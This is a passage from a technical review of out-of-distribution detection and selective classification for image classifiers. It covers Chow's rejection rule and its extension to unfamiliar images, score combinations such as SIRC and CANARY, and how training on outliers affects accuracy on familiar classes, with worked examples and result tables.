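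OE offers no general equivalent. In the euro-coin example, an outlier and a familiar coin shown from its common side can get identical outputs, so no formula applied to those outputs could raise one's probability and lower the other's.

### Which images a calibration error covers

The outlier share also affects how to interpret the ECE of a network trained on outliers. If 90% of the training images with a certain appearance are cats and 10% are outliers, and there are ten known classes, ideal networks would give these confidences in "cat":

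| Output | Confidence in "cat" | Right, ID images only | Right, training mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention class, all outputs | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Abstention class, rescaled over known classes | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| OE | 91% | 100% | 90% |

An abstention network that is perfectly calibrated on the mixture looks underconfident when tested only on ID images. Rescaling its known-class probabilities to sum to one fixes this, but the rescaled values are too high on the mixture. OE is underconfident on ID images and slightly overconfident on the mixture, because it still gives every outlier a 10% probability of being a cat. A low ECE on ID images is therefore no evidence that a network is well calibrated on the mixture, and training for the mixture may partly explain a high one.

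Measuring this properly requires mixing ID and OOD images in several known proportions, counting every known-class label on an OOD image as wrong, and repeating the test for each mix. The comparisons above don't do this. Thulasidasan and colleagues' main results don't report calibration error, and Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz report figures for ID and OOD images separately.

*MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) includes a calibration analysis in its tests of an outlier-trained medical system. The system combines three classifiers, specialising respectively in common diseases, rare diseases and a balance of the two, with a separate network trained to tell familiar images from outliers. The main reported results are average reductions in FPR95 of 8.45% on retinal images, 13.02% on skin images and 36.90% on tissue slides. The proportion of unfamiliar images a clinic receives affects the calibration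 of the separate network's probabilities but not FPR95, which measures error rates on familiar and unfamiliar images separately.

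## Rejecting likely mistakes and unfamiliar images with one rule

A deployed classifier can mislabel an image of a known class or give a known label to an image of something else. Anyone who acts on the labels wants the system to reject both kinds of image, but researchers usually design and test a score for only one.

A score can be excellent at detecting OOD images and poor at detecting mistakes. Suppose a classifier receives 100 ID images, of which it labels 80 correctly and 20 wrongly, and 100 OOD images. Score A is 0.9 for the correct answers, 0.4 for the mistakes and 0.5 for the OOD images. Score B is 0.9 for every ID image and 0.5 for every OOD image. As an OOD detector, B has an AUROC of 100% and A only 80%, because A ranks the ID mistakes below the OOD images. But a threshold of 0.6 on A accepts exactly the 80 correct answers, while no threshold on B can separate the correct answers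 from the mistakes.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The energy score separated ID images from iNaturalist images better than MSP did, but it was no better at separating correctly classified ID images from iNaturalist images. Its advantage came from giving misclassified ID images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones.

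This can happen because energy measures how strongly an image activates the known classes as a group, not whether one class is clearly ahead. A two-class network might output logits of 5 and 5 for one image, and 5.69 and −5 for another. Both images have an energy of −5.69, but the network's confidence is 50% on the first and almost 100% on the second.

### Chow's rule

The best rule for ID mistakes has been known since 1970, when C. K. Chow published it. Suppose a mistake costs 1, a rejection costs c and a correct label costs nothing. If the most likely class has probability p, labelling the image has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore reject the image when:

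1 − p > c

With c = 0.2, Chow's rule rejects every image whose most likely class has a probability below 80%. For each image, it either classifies or rejects, whichever has the lower expected loss, so no other rule has a lower expected loss overall. Thresholding MSP is Chow's rule with the network's confidence in place of the true probability.

The rule assumes that every image belongs to a known class. An OOD image doesn't, so any label the classifier gives it is wrong, whatever p is.

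### Adding unfamiliar images to the calculation

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend Chow's calculation to both kinds of failure. They give a cost of c_in to rejecting an ID image, c_out to accepting an OOD image, and 1 − c_in − c_out to accepting an ID image with the wrong label. Rejecting an OOD image costs nothing. The total to minimise is:

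L = (1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(accepted and mislabelled) + c_in · P_in(rejected) + c_out · P_out(accepted)

Here P_in is a share of all ID images and P_out is a share of all OOD images. As with Chow's rule, the system can minimise the total by making the cheaper choice for each image x. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of ID and OOD images at x, and let p be the probability of the most likely class if x is ID. The two choices add these amounts to the total:

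- accepting x adds (1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − p) · p_in(x) + c_out · p_out(x)
- rejecting x adds c_in · p_in(x)

Dividing both by p_in(x) gives the joint rule, which is to reject x when:

(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − p) + c_out · p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c_in

The system always rejects an image x if in-distribution images never look like it, meaning p_in(x) is zero. It still labels each accepted image with its most likely known class.

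With c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.3, an accepted ID mistake costs 0.5. The table applies the rule to three images.

| Highest class probability | p_out(x) / p_in(x) | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.08 | Accept |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.305 | Reject |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.225 | Reject |

A threshold on confidence could not reproduce these decisions, because any threshold that accepts the image with a probability of 0.90 also accepts the one with 0.99. A threshold on the density ratio could not reproduce them either, because any threshold that accepts at least one of the images also accepts the one with a ratio of 0.

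The joint rule amounts to a confidence threshold that varies by image. At these costs, the system rejects an image when p is below 0.6 + 0.6 · p_out(x)/p_in(x). The threshold is 60% for an image that looks nothing like the OOD images and 90% for one with a ratio of 0.5. Above a ratio of 2/3, the system rejects the image even if p is 100%.

Setting c_out to zero removes the density ratio and leaves a version of Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, in-distribution mistakes have zero weight, so the rule no longer depends on confidence, only on the density ratio.

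In practice, a developer is unlikely to know c_in and c_out, so Narasimhan and colleagues instead ask for the relative penalty for accepting an OOD image and the share of all images the system may reject. The developer also needs to estimate what share of deployment images are ID, and they suggest inspecting past inputs to do this. One remaining number then determines both c_in and c_out, and the developer adjusts it until the system rejects the permitted share.

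Confidence alone can fail badly even if the unfamiliar images all come from a single class. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, proves this for the case where ID mistakes carry no penalty. Suppose 40% of images with one appearance are cats, 40% are dogs and 20% are foxes, while 9% of images with another appearance are cats, 1% are dogs and 90% are foxes. An ideal classifier that knows only cats and dogs has 50% confidence on the first appearance and 90% on the second. A confidence threshold would therefore reject the first before the second, although the second is far more likely to be a fox.

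### Estimating the two terms

The joint rule requires the true probabilities and densities, which are unknown in practice. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate them in one of two ways, depending on the data available.

A developer with only ID images can use MSP for p and an existing OOD score for the ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x). The experiments used two such scores, both computed from the network's features. One is the sum of the features' absolute values. The other, the residual, measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions in which ID images vary. Neither was designed to estimate a density ratio, so a score could rank images well but have the wrong scale, and the system would then give unfamiliarity too much or too little weight relative to confidence.

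If unlabelled images from deployment are available, the developer can train the network with an extra output that tells labelled ID images from deployment images. This output estimates how much more common an appearance is in the deployment mixture than among ID images. But the mixture also contains ID images, so the ratio needs correcting. If a share m of the mixture is ID, then:

p_out(x) / p_in(x) = [ p_mix(x) / p_in(x) − m ] / (1 − m)

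Narasimhan and colleagues estimate m by averaging p_mix(x)/p_in(x) over images that are certainly ID, because this ratio equals m for any image that never occurs as OOD.

The correction magnifies errors when OOD images are rare. Suppose 90% of the mixture is ID and the network estimates p_mix(x)/p_in(x) at 1.2. The corrected ratio is (1.2 − 0.9)/0.1 = 3. An estimate of 1.1 would have given 2, so an error of 0.1 in the estimate changes the corrected ratio by 1.

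A network with an abstention class can also supply both terms. If it was trained on equal numbers of ID images and outliers and gives class K+1 a probability of 20%, the estimated density ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Rescaling its known-class probabilities to sum to one gives p.

Such a network doesn't need the full formula in one special case. Suppose accepting an OOD image and misclassifying an ID image each carry a penalty of 1, any rejection carries a penalty of c, and outliers are as common in use as in training and look the same. The system should then reject an image when the probability of a correct label is below 1 − c. In the ideal case, that probability is the network's highest known-class probability. Thresholding this output is therefore Chow's rule with "none of these" included among the possible truths. If accepting an OOD image is much worse than misclassifying an ID image, the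 probabilities of these two errors need separate weights.

### How well the estimates work

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, with equal numbers of ID and OOD test images. They counted each accepted OOD image as 0.75 and each accepted ID mistake as 0.25, divided the total by the number of accepted images, and averaged the result over all rejection rates. Lower values are better. The table compares MSP with the joint rule under three kinds of training data. The version without outliers uses the residual. "Matching" images come from the same collection as the OOD test images.

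| OOD test set | MSP | Joint rule, no outliers | Joint rule, random web images | Joint rule, matching images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.307 | 0.205 | 0.289 | 0.221 |
| Places365 scenes | 0.338 | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.199 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.323 | 0.240 | 0.243 | 0.209 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.218 |

The joint rule beats MSP everywhere in this table, but the best version depends on the outliers. On house numbers, the version without outliers beats even the one with matching images. Random web images help little there, presumably because they don't look much like house numbers.

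An abstention class trained on the same data came closer to the joint rule than MSP did. With matching images, its cost was 0.017 to 0.028 higher than the joint rule's on these four test sets. But when the outliers came from OpenImages, the abstention class did better than the joint rule on house numbers, LSUN and textures. A theoretically optimal rule can do worse than a simpler one if its estimate of the density ratio is poor.

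The results without outliers are less reliable on ImageNet. With a pre-trained ResNet-101, the residual version had a lower cost than MSP on five of eight OOD test sets, including photographs of faces (0.145, compared with 0.241 for MSP). It had a higher cost on the other three, including ImageNet-O (0.378, compared with 0.325). The version that adds up feature values did worse than MSP on all eight.

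### Adding a second score to softmax confidence

Xia and Bouganis had already proposed a simpler combination called SIRC, for "softmax information retaining combination". It starts from a softmax score S₁, such as MSP, and adjusts it with a feature score S₂ that tends to be lower for OOD images:

C = −(S₁max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

S₁max is the highest value S₁ can take, which is 1 for MSP. The first bracket measures the network's uncertainty about its label, and the second bracket multiplies that uncertainty when the features look unusual. The system rejects images with low C.

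Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of ID images, and b to one divided by the standard deviation. The rule multiplies an image's doubt by only 1.05 when its S₂ is average, so S₂ barely affects that image's ranking. The factor rises to 2 at three standard deviations below average and to 21 at six. An image with 90% confidence and an average S₂ therefore has an adjusted doubt of 0.105, while an image with 99% confidence and an S₂ six standard deviations below average has an adjusted doubt of 0.21, so the system rejects the more confident image sooner.

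The table shows the shares of ID mistakes and OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of correctly labelled ID images. The results are for the ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet classes, averaged over five training runs. ViM, the OOD detector in the third row, adds energy and the residual.

| Score | ID mistakes accepted | OOD images accepted, average of nine sets |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
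| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC, MSP with residual | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| SIRC, entropy with residual | 54.0% | 30.1% |

SIRC with MSP accepts about as few OOD images as the energy score does, without accepting more ID mistakes than MSP alone. Much of the gain comes from images that look very different from the training data. The share accepted fell from 56.8% to 11.0% on random noise and from 36.6% to 19.8% on textures. On ImageNet classes chosen to resemble the known ones, the share stayed at about 60%.

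The best choice also depends on the share of OOD images. Xia and Bouganis varied this share in their tests and found that plain MSP did best when nearly all images were ID. As the share of OOD images grew, SIRC, which combines entropy with the residual, did better than MSP. It also improved on MSP more consistently than energy or ViM did.

Narasimhan and colleagues object that SIRC multiplies its two parts, whereas the optimal rule adds them. If a network has 99.99% confidence in a label, the factor of 21 raises the doubt from 0.0001 to only 0.0021, so the system will probably accept the image however strange its features are. Under the joint rule, a high enough density ratio leads to rejection at any confidence. But multiplication also limits the effect of a poor second score. On ImageNet, SIRC with the summed feature values stayed close to MSP on every test set, while the joint rule with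 the same score did worse on all of them.

### Outlier training and ordinary mistakes

Outlier exposure (OE) can make a network's ordinary mistakes harder to detect. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *OpenMix* by training three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For outliers, they used 300,000 random images that excluded the CIFAR classes.

OE worsened mistake detection in all six comparisons. FPR95, here presumably the share of mistakes accepted when 95% of correct answers are accepted, rose by 3.6 to 8.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 5.5 to 7.6 points on CIFAR-100. The largest increase, from 30.2% to 38.8%, was for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. AUROC fell by one to two points on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it fell by 1.7 points for one network and hardly changed for the other two, so on that dataset OE mainly harms detection at thresholds that accept most correct answers.

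Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the network's features. They divided the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between classes, and found that OE lowered this ratio, so each class occupied a tighter region relative to the gaps between classes. This helps to keep OOD images out, but a misclassified ID image usually lies close to correctly classified images of the class it was mistaken for, and a tighter region leaves less room to tell them apart.

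OpenMix trains a network to assign outliers to an abstention class, "none of these", instead of giving the known classes equal probabilities. Adding the class alone did little to improve the detection of mistakes, which OpenMix's developers attribute to the large difference between outliers and the ID images a network gets wrong. OpenMix therefore blends each outlier with an ID image, as MixOE does, but gives the outlier's share of the target to "none of these" instead of spreading it over the known classes. A blend of 60% cat image and 40% outlier has a target of 60% "cat" and 40% "none of these". These blends contain only partial evidence for a class and are closer to difficult ID images than pure outliers are.

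Zhu and colleagues report that OpenMix improves detection of both ID mistakes and OOD images. Their results suggest that OE's weakness comes from its particular target and choice of training images, rather than from using outlier data at all.

### Two scores with two thresholds

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, keep the two decisions separate by accepting an image only if its OOD score is above one threshold and its confidence is above another. A developer can therefore pair MSP with any OOD detector without putting the scores on a common scale.

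Separate thresholds, however, can't weigh one risk against the other. At the costs in the earlier example, the joint rule accepts a class probability as low as 60% if the density ratio is zero, and a ratio as high as 0.67 if the class probability is 100%. Thresholds at those two limits would accept an image with a probability of 62% and a ratio of 0.5. The joint rule adds the two moderate risks, which gives the same image a score of 0.19 + 0.15 = 0.34, and rejects it because the limit is 0.2.

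Li and colleagues propose two metrics for such systems. DS-F1, where DS stands for "double scoring", combines precision, the share of accepted images with correct labels, and recall, the share of all ID images that the system accepts and labels correctly:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. In the earlier example with 800 ID and 200 OOD images, the system accepted 820 images and labelled 732 correctly. That gives a precision of 89.3%, a recall of 91.5% and an F1 of 90.4%.

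DS-AURC extends the area under the risk-coverage curve. For each share of ID images accepted, it uses the pair of thresholds that gives the lowest error rate on accepted images, counting every accepted OOD image as an error. It then averages those error rates.

The next table shows DS-AURC on OpenOOD's test sets when MSP supplies both scores and when MSP is paired with whichever other score did best.

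| Network and ID set | Near-OOD, MSP only | Near-OOD, best pair | Far-OOD, MSP only | Far-OOD, best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 20.2% | 19.6% | 36.8% | 31.3% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet-1K | 24.1% | 22.6% | 9.8% | 7.7% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet-1K | 16.8% | 14.6% | 4.8% | 3.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that OOD scores help a lot on far-OOD images but little on near-OOD images. This clearly holds for the ResNet-18, but less well for DINOv3, a large vision transformer, where the near-OOD error rate falls by 2.2 points and the far-OOD rate by 0.9. With ReAct as the OOD score, DS-F1 also rises more on near-OOD images (1.4 points) than on far-OOD images (1.0). A stronger network's features may make near-OOD detection easier.

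The metrics are also optimistic. Adding a score can never make either one worse, because one of the allowed threshold pairs gives the same result as leaving that score out. Both metrics are calculated at the best thresholds for the test set, and finding those requires test labels that a developer would not have.

In another experiment, they chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then tested them with MNIST digits as the OOD images. Together, the two scores reached an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.4% for MSP alone and 24.9% for ReAct alone. Choosing the thresholds on the test images would have raised the combined F1 to 31.9%, with the confidence threshold at 0.37 instead of 0.93. Adding a second score therefore helped, but much less than knowing which OOD images would appear would have.

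The joint rule performed worse in these tests than in those of Narasimhan and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, with the summed feature values as the OOD score, its single-score AURC was almost identical to MSP's on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. With the residual as the OOD score, it improved the far-OOD AURC by only about one point. The networks, test sets and relative weights given to different errors all differ, so this doesn't contradict the earlier results, but it suggests that those results depend heavily on the setup.

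Better training reduced the near-OOD error rate more than any added score did on the ResNet-18. Li and colleagues' SURE+ recipe combines altered and blended training images, a search for flat minima and averaging of the network's weights over training. It lowered DS-AURC from 20.2% to 17.3% with MSP as the only score and without using outliers. Part of that improvement comes from the classifier making fewer mistakes.

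### When a second score lets more mistakes through

Adding another score to a combined score may make it worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) added a feature distance to MSP and entropy on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. This is the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class, with each feature scaled by its standard deviation. A logistic regression fitted on 1,000 labelled images then estimated the probability of a mistake from the three scores.

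The table shows how many of the classifier's 708 mistakes on 10,000 test images remain among the images each score trusts most.

| Score | Top 5,000 | Top 7,000 | Top 8,000 | Top 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 8 | 43 | 98 | 281 |
| MSP and entropy | 8 | 43 | 99 | 282 |
| Feature distance | 48 | 157 | 269 | 461 |
| All three | 34 | 111 | 171 | 286 |

When the rule combined distance with entropy, the 5,000 most trusted predictions included 34 mistakes, compared with 8 when it used entropy alone. The difference nearly disappeared when the system accepted 9,000 images, so the extra mistakes are concentrated among the predictions a user would expect to be most reliable.

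Gogulapati suggests that this happens because most images have confidence close to 100%. The small differences among them still help to rank mistakes below correct answers, but a distance term on a similar scale to the other inputs can easily change that ranking. Logistic regression doesn't prevent this, since it fits the probability of a mistake rather than the ranking. These explanations are untested.

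The poorer ranking also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate. Gogulapati used up to 1,000 further labelled images to choose a threshold, and required a statistical upper bound on the error rate to be at most 5%. With all 1,000 images, a threshold on entropy accepted 846 and made 15 mistakes. Its error rate was 1.8%, but the upper bound was 4.0% because it had to hold for 315 candidate rules at once. That threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images, compared with 80.6% for the combination of all three scores. With only 250 labelled images, a threshold on entropy still met the requirement and accepted 70.8% of the test images, but no threshold on the combination met it.

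The experiment used one dataset, one training run and a simple distance measure, and it included no OOD images. It therefore doesn't conflict with the finding that a second score helps to reject far-OOD images, but it does show that such a score can worsen results on familiar ones.

A more careful combination can avoid this drawback. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) found that MSP already contains most of what feature distances reveal about mistakes. Measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to all training images raised AUROC by 5.6 points when distance was the only score, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined distance with MSP.

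Their method, CANARY, first removes the main directions of variation from the features, because those mostly separate the classes. In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. It then converts both this distance and MSP into percentiles among correctly labelled validation images, and combines them:

S = w · ln(MSP percentile) + (1 − w) · ln(distance percentile)

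The distance percentile is the share of those validation images that lie farther away, so it is low for unusual images. Shin and Kim choose w to maximise AUROC on ID validation images. If distance does not improve AUROC, they can choose a w close to 1, which leaves MSP's ranking almost unchanged. Gogulapati's logistic regression was not fitted to preserve that ranking.

Shin and Kim compared CANARY with MSP in 385 combinations of network and altered or restyled test images. CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of them, measured by AURC after subtracting the best value possible for each classifier's accuracy. The gains were larger where MSP was weaker. They could be very small, such as 0.42 and 0.08 points of AUROC for two versions of the same vision transformer. All these images belonged to known classes, so the tests measure how well CANARY finds mistakes under covariate shift, not whether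 it rejects unknown classes.

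## What happens to accuracy on familiar images

Teaching an image classifier to abstain rarely makes it more accurate on familiar images. Raw accuracy stays the same when a developer only adds a threshold to a finished classifier. When the developer retrains the classifier on outliers, raw accuracy usually falls, by a fraction of a point to almost three points in the comparisons below. The few reported gains either are too small to tell from chance or come from comparing networks with unequal amounts of training.

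A threshold raises accuracy on the images a system accepts, but only by leaving others unanswered. Post-hoc scores can't change raw accuracy. This also holds for ASH and ReAct, which alter the network's activations and so could change the label, as long as the system takes the label from the unaltered network and uses the altered activations only to decide whether to accept the image.

### How large a difference has to be

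Training the same network twice gives slightly different accuracies because the initial weights and the image order are random. Genç and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 five times on each dataset with ordinary cross-entropy loss, using OpenOOD's data splits. Mean accuracy (± standard deviation) was 94.95% ± 0.25 on CIFAR-10, 77.10% ± 0.28 on CIFAR-100 and 86.66% ± 0.22 on ImageNet-200.

If other networks vary about as much, two single runs of the same method will differ by more than 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, 0.8 on CIFAR-100 or 0.6 on ImageNet-200 only about one time in twenty. These limits are rough because each relies on a standard deviation estimated from only five runs. Averaging over runs makes smaller differences detectable, such as about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 with five runs of each method.

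The choice of test images also adds uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues keep 1,000 of CIFAR-10's test images for validation and test on the other 9,000. At 95% accuracy, the standard error with 9,000 images is 0.23 percentage points. Networks tested on the same images share much of this error, so it affects comparisons between them less than predictions of how well each would do on new photographs.

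### Accuracy before and after outlier training

Shen and colleagues report ID accuracy for several older methods and for their own, RecOE, which fits one set of feature directions to ID images and another to outliers. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026) reports ID accuracy for three ways of continuing a network's training, each with and without outlier exposure (OE). The table combines these results with one row each from Bisgin and colleagues' ImageNet tests and Shah's apple-leaf study. "Equal training" means the network trained without outliers had the same amount of training as the one trained with them.

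| Method | ID set | Raw accuracy | AUROC | Equal training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | CIFAR-10 | 94.84% → 94.51% ± 0.06 | 90.6% → 97.5% | No | Shen and colleagues |
| Energy fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | 94.84% → 94.51% ± 0.01 | 92.0% → 90.9% | No | Shen and colleagues |
| MixOE | CIFAR-10 | 94.84% → 94.98% ± 0.02 | 90.6% → 97.5% | No | Shen and colleagues |
| RecOE | CIFAR-10 | 94.84% → 94.65% ± 0.06 | 90.6% → 98.7% | No | Shen and colleagues |
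| OE, ordinary fine-tuning | CIFAR-100 | 73.94% → 73.94% | 74.2% → 76.4% | Yes | Shinohara and Aizawa |
| OE, weight averaging | CIFAR-100 | 72.55% → 69.94% | 73.7% → 74.6% | Yes | Shinohara and Aizawa |
| OE, corrected weight averaging | CIFAR-100 | 75.04% → 72.69% | 76.2% → 78.9% | Yes | Shinohara and Aizawa |
| OE | ImageNet-1K | 68.72% → 75.90% ± 0.00 | 76.7% → 81.6% | No | Shen and colleagues |
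| RecOE | ImageNet-1K | 68.72% → 75.69% ± 0.07 | 76.7% → 91.1% | No | Shen and colleagues |
| Abstention class | ImageNet dogs | 67.8% → 66.6% | 78.1% → 95.7% | Yes | Bisgin and colleagues |
| Abstention class | Apple leaves | 94.2% → 94.4% (balanced) | 79.4% → 99.9% | Yes | Shah |

The AUROC figures are averages over each paper's OOD test sets, except in the last two rows. The OOD images for the dog classifier come from the outlier classes used in training, and those for the apple-leaf classifier are of flowers. The AUROC before outlier training is based on maximum softmax probability (MSP), except for energy fine-tuning, which uses the energy score, and the apple-leaf row, which uses the highest sigmoid output.

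The clearest losses are on CIFAR-100, where adding OE to the two kinds of weight averaging lowered accuracy by 2.6 and 2.4 points. Shinohara and Aizawa give only one figure per method, but these losses are about three times the difference that chance would normally produce between two runs. The abstention class lowered the dog classifier's accuracy by 1.2 points.

On CIFAR-10, OE lost 0.33 points and RecOE lost 0.19, or 33 and 19 images in 10,000. The standard deviations are 0.06, so randomness during fine-tuning can't explain the drops. But the repeated runs presumably all started from one trained network, so the standard deviations would not include the larger variation between networks trained from scratch. Some of the loss may also come from the ten extra epochs of training that OE and RecOE had and the plain classifier didn't, rather than from the outliers.

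MixOE improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.14 points, but blending images is a common way to improve accuracy even without outliers. Two separately trained networks might also differ by 0.7 points, much more than this gain.

The apple-leaf study's 0.2-point gain could come from two or three images. Only 237 test images show powdery mildew, so each one classified correctly adds 0.08 points to balanced accuracy.

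AUROC fell only in the row for energy fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, mostly because of Places365, where it dropped from 89.9% to 68.3%. However, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the share of OOD images accepted improved from 32.8% to 18.2% on average. A developer who looked only at AUROC would miss this gain and conclude that training on outliers had made detection worse.

### A gain of seven points on ImageNet

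In Shen and colleagues' ImageNet-1K results, every network fine-tuned on outliers is 4 to 8 points more accurate than the plain classifier. This is not strong evidence that outliers help classification, because the plain classifier's accuracy is only 68.7%, whereas a standard ResNet-50 normally reaches about 76.2%, the figure in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The fine-tuned networks therefore end up close to the normal accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained without outliers.

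The cause of the low baseline is uncertain. The test images may have been cropped or resized differently from the network's original training images, and four epochs of fine-tuning may have let it adapt. Another experiment in the paper supports the idea that further training alone helps. Shen and colleagues froze the rest of the network and retrained only the last layer, using the classification loss on ID images. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.1%, even though outliers had no influence on that classifier.

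A matched baseline would fine-tune the whole network for four epochs on ID images alone. If the baseline were the usual 76.2% accuracy, OE (75.9%) and RecOE (75.7%) would lose 0.3 and 0.5 points instead of gaining about 7.

One version of RecOE keeps the whole network frozen and uses outliers to adjust only the two sets of directions that the detector uses. Raw accuracy therefore stays at 68.7%, while AUROC rises from 76.7% to 88.2%. Training the network too raises AUROC to 91.1%, but each epoch takes about ten times as long. The outliers may contribute little to the frozen version's gain, however, since Mahalanobis++, a distance score that uses no outliers, reached 88.1% on the same frozen network.

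Shen and colleagues also trained on 100 ImageNet classes, with 800 others as outliers. RecOE had higher accuracy than OE (78.9% against 77.3%) but a lower AUROC (80.8% against 85.8%). The comparison didn't include a plain classifier, so it doesn't show whether either method raised or lowered accuracy.

### Outliers and weight averaging

The comparison on CIFAR-100 is better matched. Shinohara and Aizawa trained a ResNet-50 for 200 epochs and saved its weights after each one. They then continued training for another 50 epochs in three ways.

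Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight freely. Trainable weight averaging builds the final network as a weighted sum of saved networks and learns how much each one contributes. The third method, the paper's own, adds a correction for one part of each saved network.

The correction starts from the fact that a layer's weights form a matrix, which can be written as a sum of simpler matrices, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. Earlier research found that the largest of these components can contribute more to overconfidence on OOD images than to accuracy on ID images. Deleting it might also remove something useful for classification, so the method learns how much of it to keep:

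θ = Σₘ αₘ qₘ + Σₘ (αₘ − βₘ) rₘ

Here θ is the final set of weights, rₘ is the largest component from saved network m, and qₘ is the rest of that network. If αₘ is 0.5 and βₘ is 0.2, the final network includes 0.5 times qₘ and 0.3 times rₘ. Ordinary weight averaging sets every βₘ to zero. The correction worked best when applied only to the final classification layer.

Without outliers, the correction raised raw accuracy from 72.6% to 75.0%, 1.1 points above ordinary fine-tuning. Average AUROC with MSP also rose, from 73.7% to 76.2%. Accuracy and detection can therefore improve together when a developer changes how a network learns from ID images. But the improvement in detection depends on the score. With the Mahalanobis detector, the correction lowered AUROC on house numbers from 84.1% to 66.3%.

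OE improved average MSP detection for all three ways of training but lowered accuracy by more than two points for both kinds of averaging. One reason may be that averaging has few adjustable values. With 200 saved networks, plain averaging learns at most 200 coefficients and the corrected version at most 400. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts millions of weights, which gives it more freedom to reduce the classification loss and the outlier loss at once.

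Ordinary fine-tuning seems to fit this explanation, but it is weak evidence that OE didn't reduce accuracy. The reported accuracy is exactly 73.94% both with and without OE, even though the detection results differ. The two networks may have tied, or somebody may have copied the number from one table to the other.

### How outliers can change the choice between known classes

In the ideal case, neither OE nor an abstention class changes how a classifier ranks the known classes, so any change in raw accuracy must come from the limits of real networks and data.

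A real network uses the same features to classify familiar images and to detect outliers. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and horses also trains on foxes as outliers. Pointed ears and fur help it tell cats from horses. Foxes have them too, so the outlier loss penalises the network for treating them as evidence of a cat. If the network relies on them less, it may mislabel some cats.

Training on outliers can also act as a mild regulariser, steering the network away from accidental patterns in the ID images. For example, if most horses in the training set stand on grass, the network may treat grass as evidence of a horse. Outlier photographs of grass without horses discourage this, which could help it label a cat on a lawn correctly. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

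The two training targets also shrink the gaps between logits by different amounts. For an outlier image, one gradient step shrinks the gap between the cat and dog logits by the learning rate η times the difference between their probabilities. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse, the gap shrinks by 0.42η under OE. With an added abstention class whose logit is 4, it shrinks by only 0.07η, because that class takes most of the probability from the known classes.

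As the abstention logit rises, the outlier loss falls towards zero and training almost stops shrinking the gap between known-class logits. Under OE, the only way to lower the loss is to make those logits more equal, so training keeps shrinking the gap until they match. OE therefore tends to erase the differences between known classes on anything that resembles an outlier, while an abstention class can leave most of them in place. This is a reason to expect an abstention class to reduce raw accuracy less than OE does, but the comparisons in the table don't test it, because none of them includes both kinds of network trained on the same data with a matched baseline.

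### Blurred, restyled and newly collected images

An ordinary ID test set may miss much of the cost, because its images look like the training images. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without OE, using the TIN-597 outliers, and tested them on familiar classes whose images looked different. They used three collections:

- STL-10, without its monkey class, which CIFAR-10 lacks
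- CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10
- CIFAR-10-C, which alters CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise, fog and snow

Averaged over three training runs, OE lowered accuracy on these images by "over 10%". Li and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or a percentage of the plain network's accuracy. If that accuracy were 80%, the loss would be more than 10 points in the first case and more than 8 in the second, and either would be several times the largest loss in the table. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell significantly.

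The formulas for the ideal outputs suggest why unusual-looking images suffer most. Suppose that, of the training images similar to a blurred photograph, 90% are outliers and only 10% are ID, and that 60% of the ID images are cats and 40% are dogs. With ten known classes, OE's ideal output is 15% for cat and 13% for dog. With an abstention class, the ideal output is 6% for cat, 4% for dog and 90% for "none of these".

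Both networks rank cat above dog, but the gap between the two logits is only 0.14 under OE, compared with 0.41 with the abstention class. An error of 0.2 toward dog would make the OE network answer "dog", while the abstention network would still rank cat above dog.

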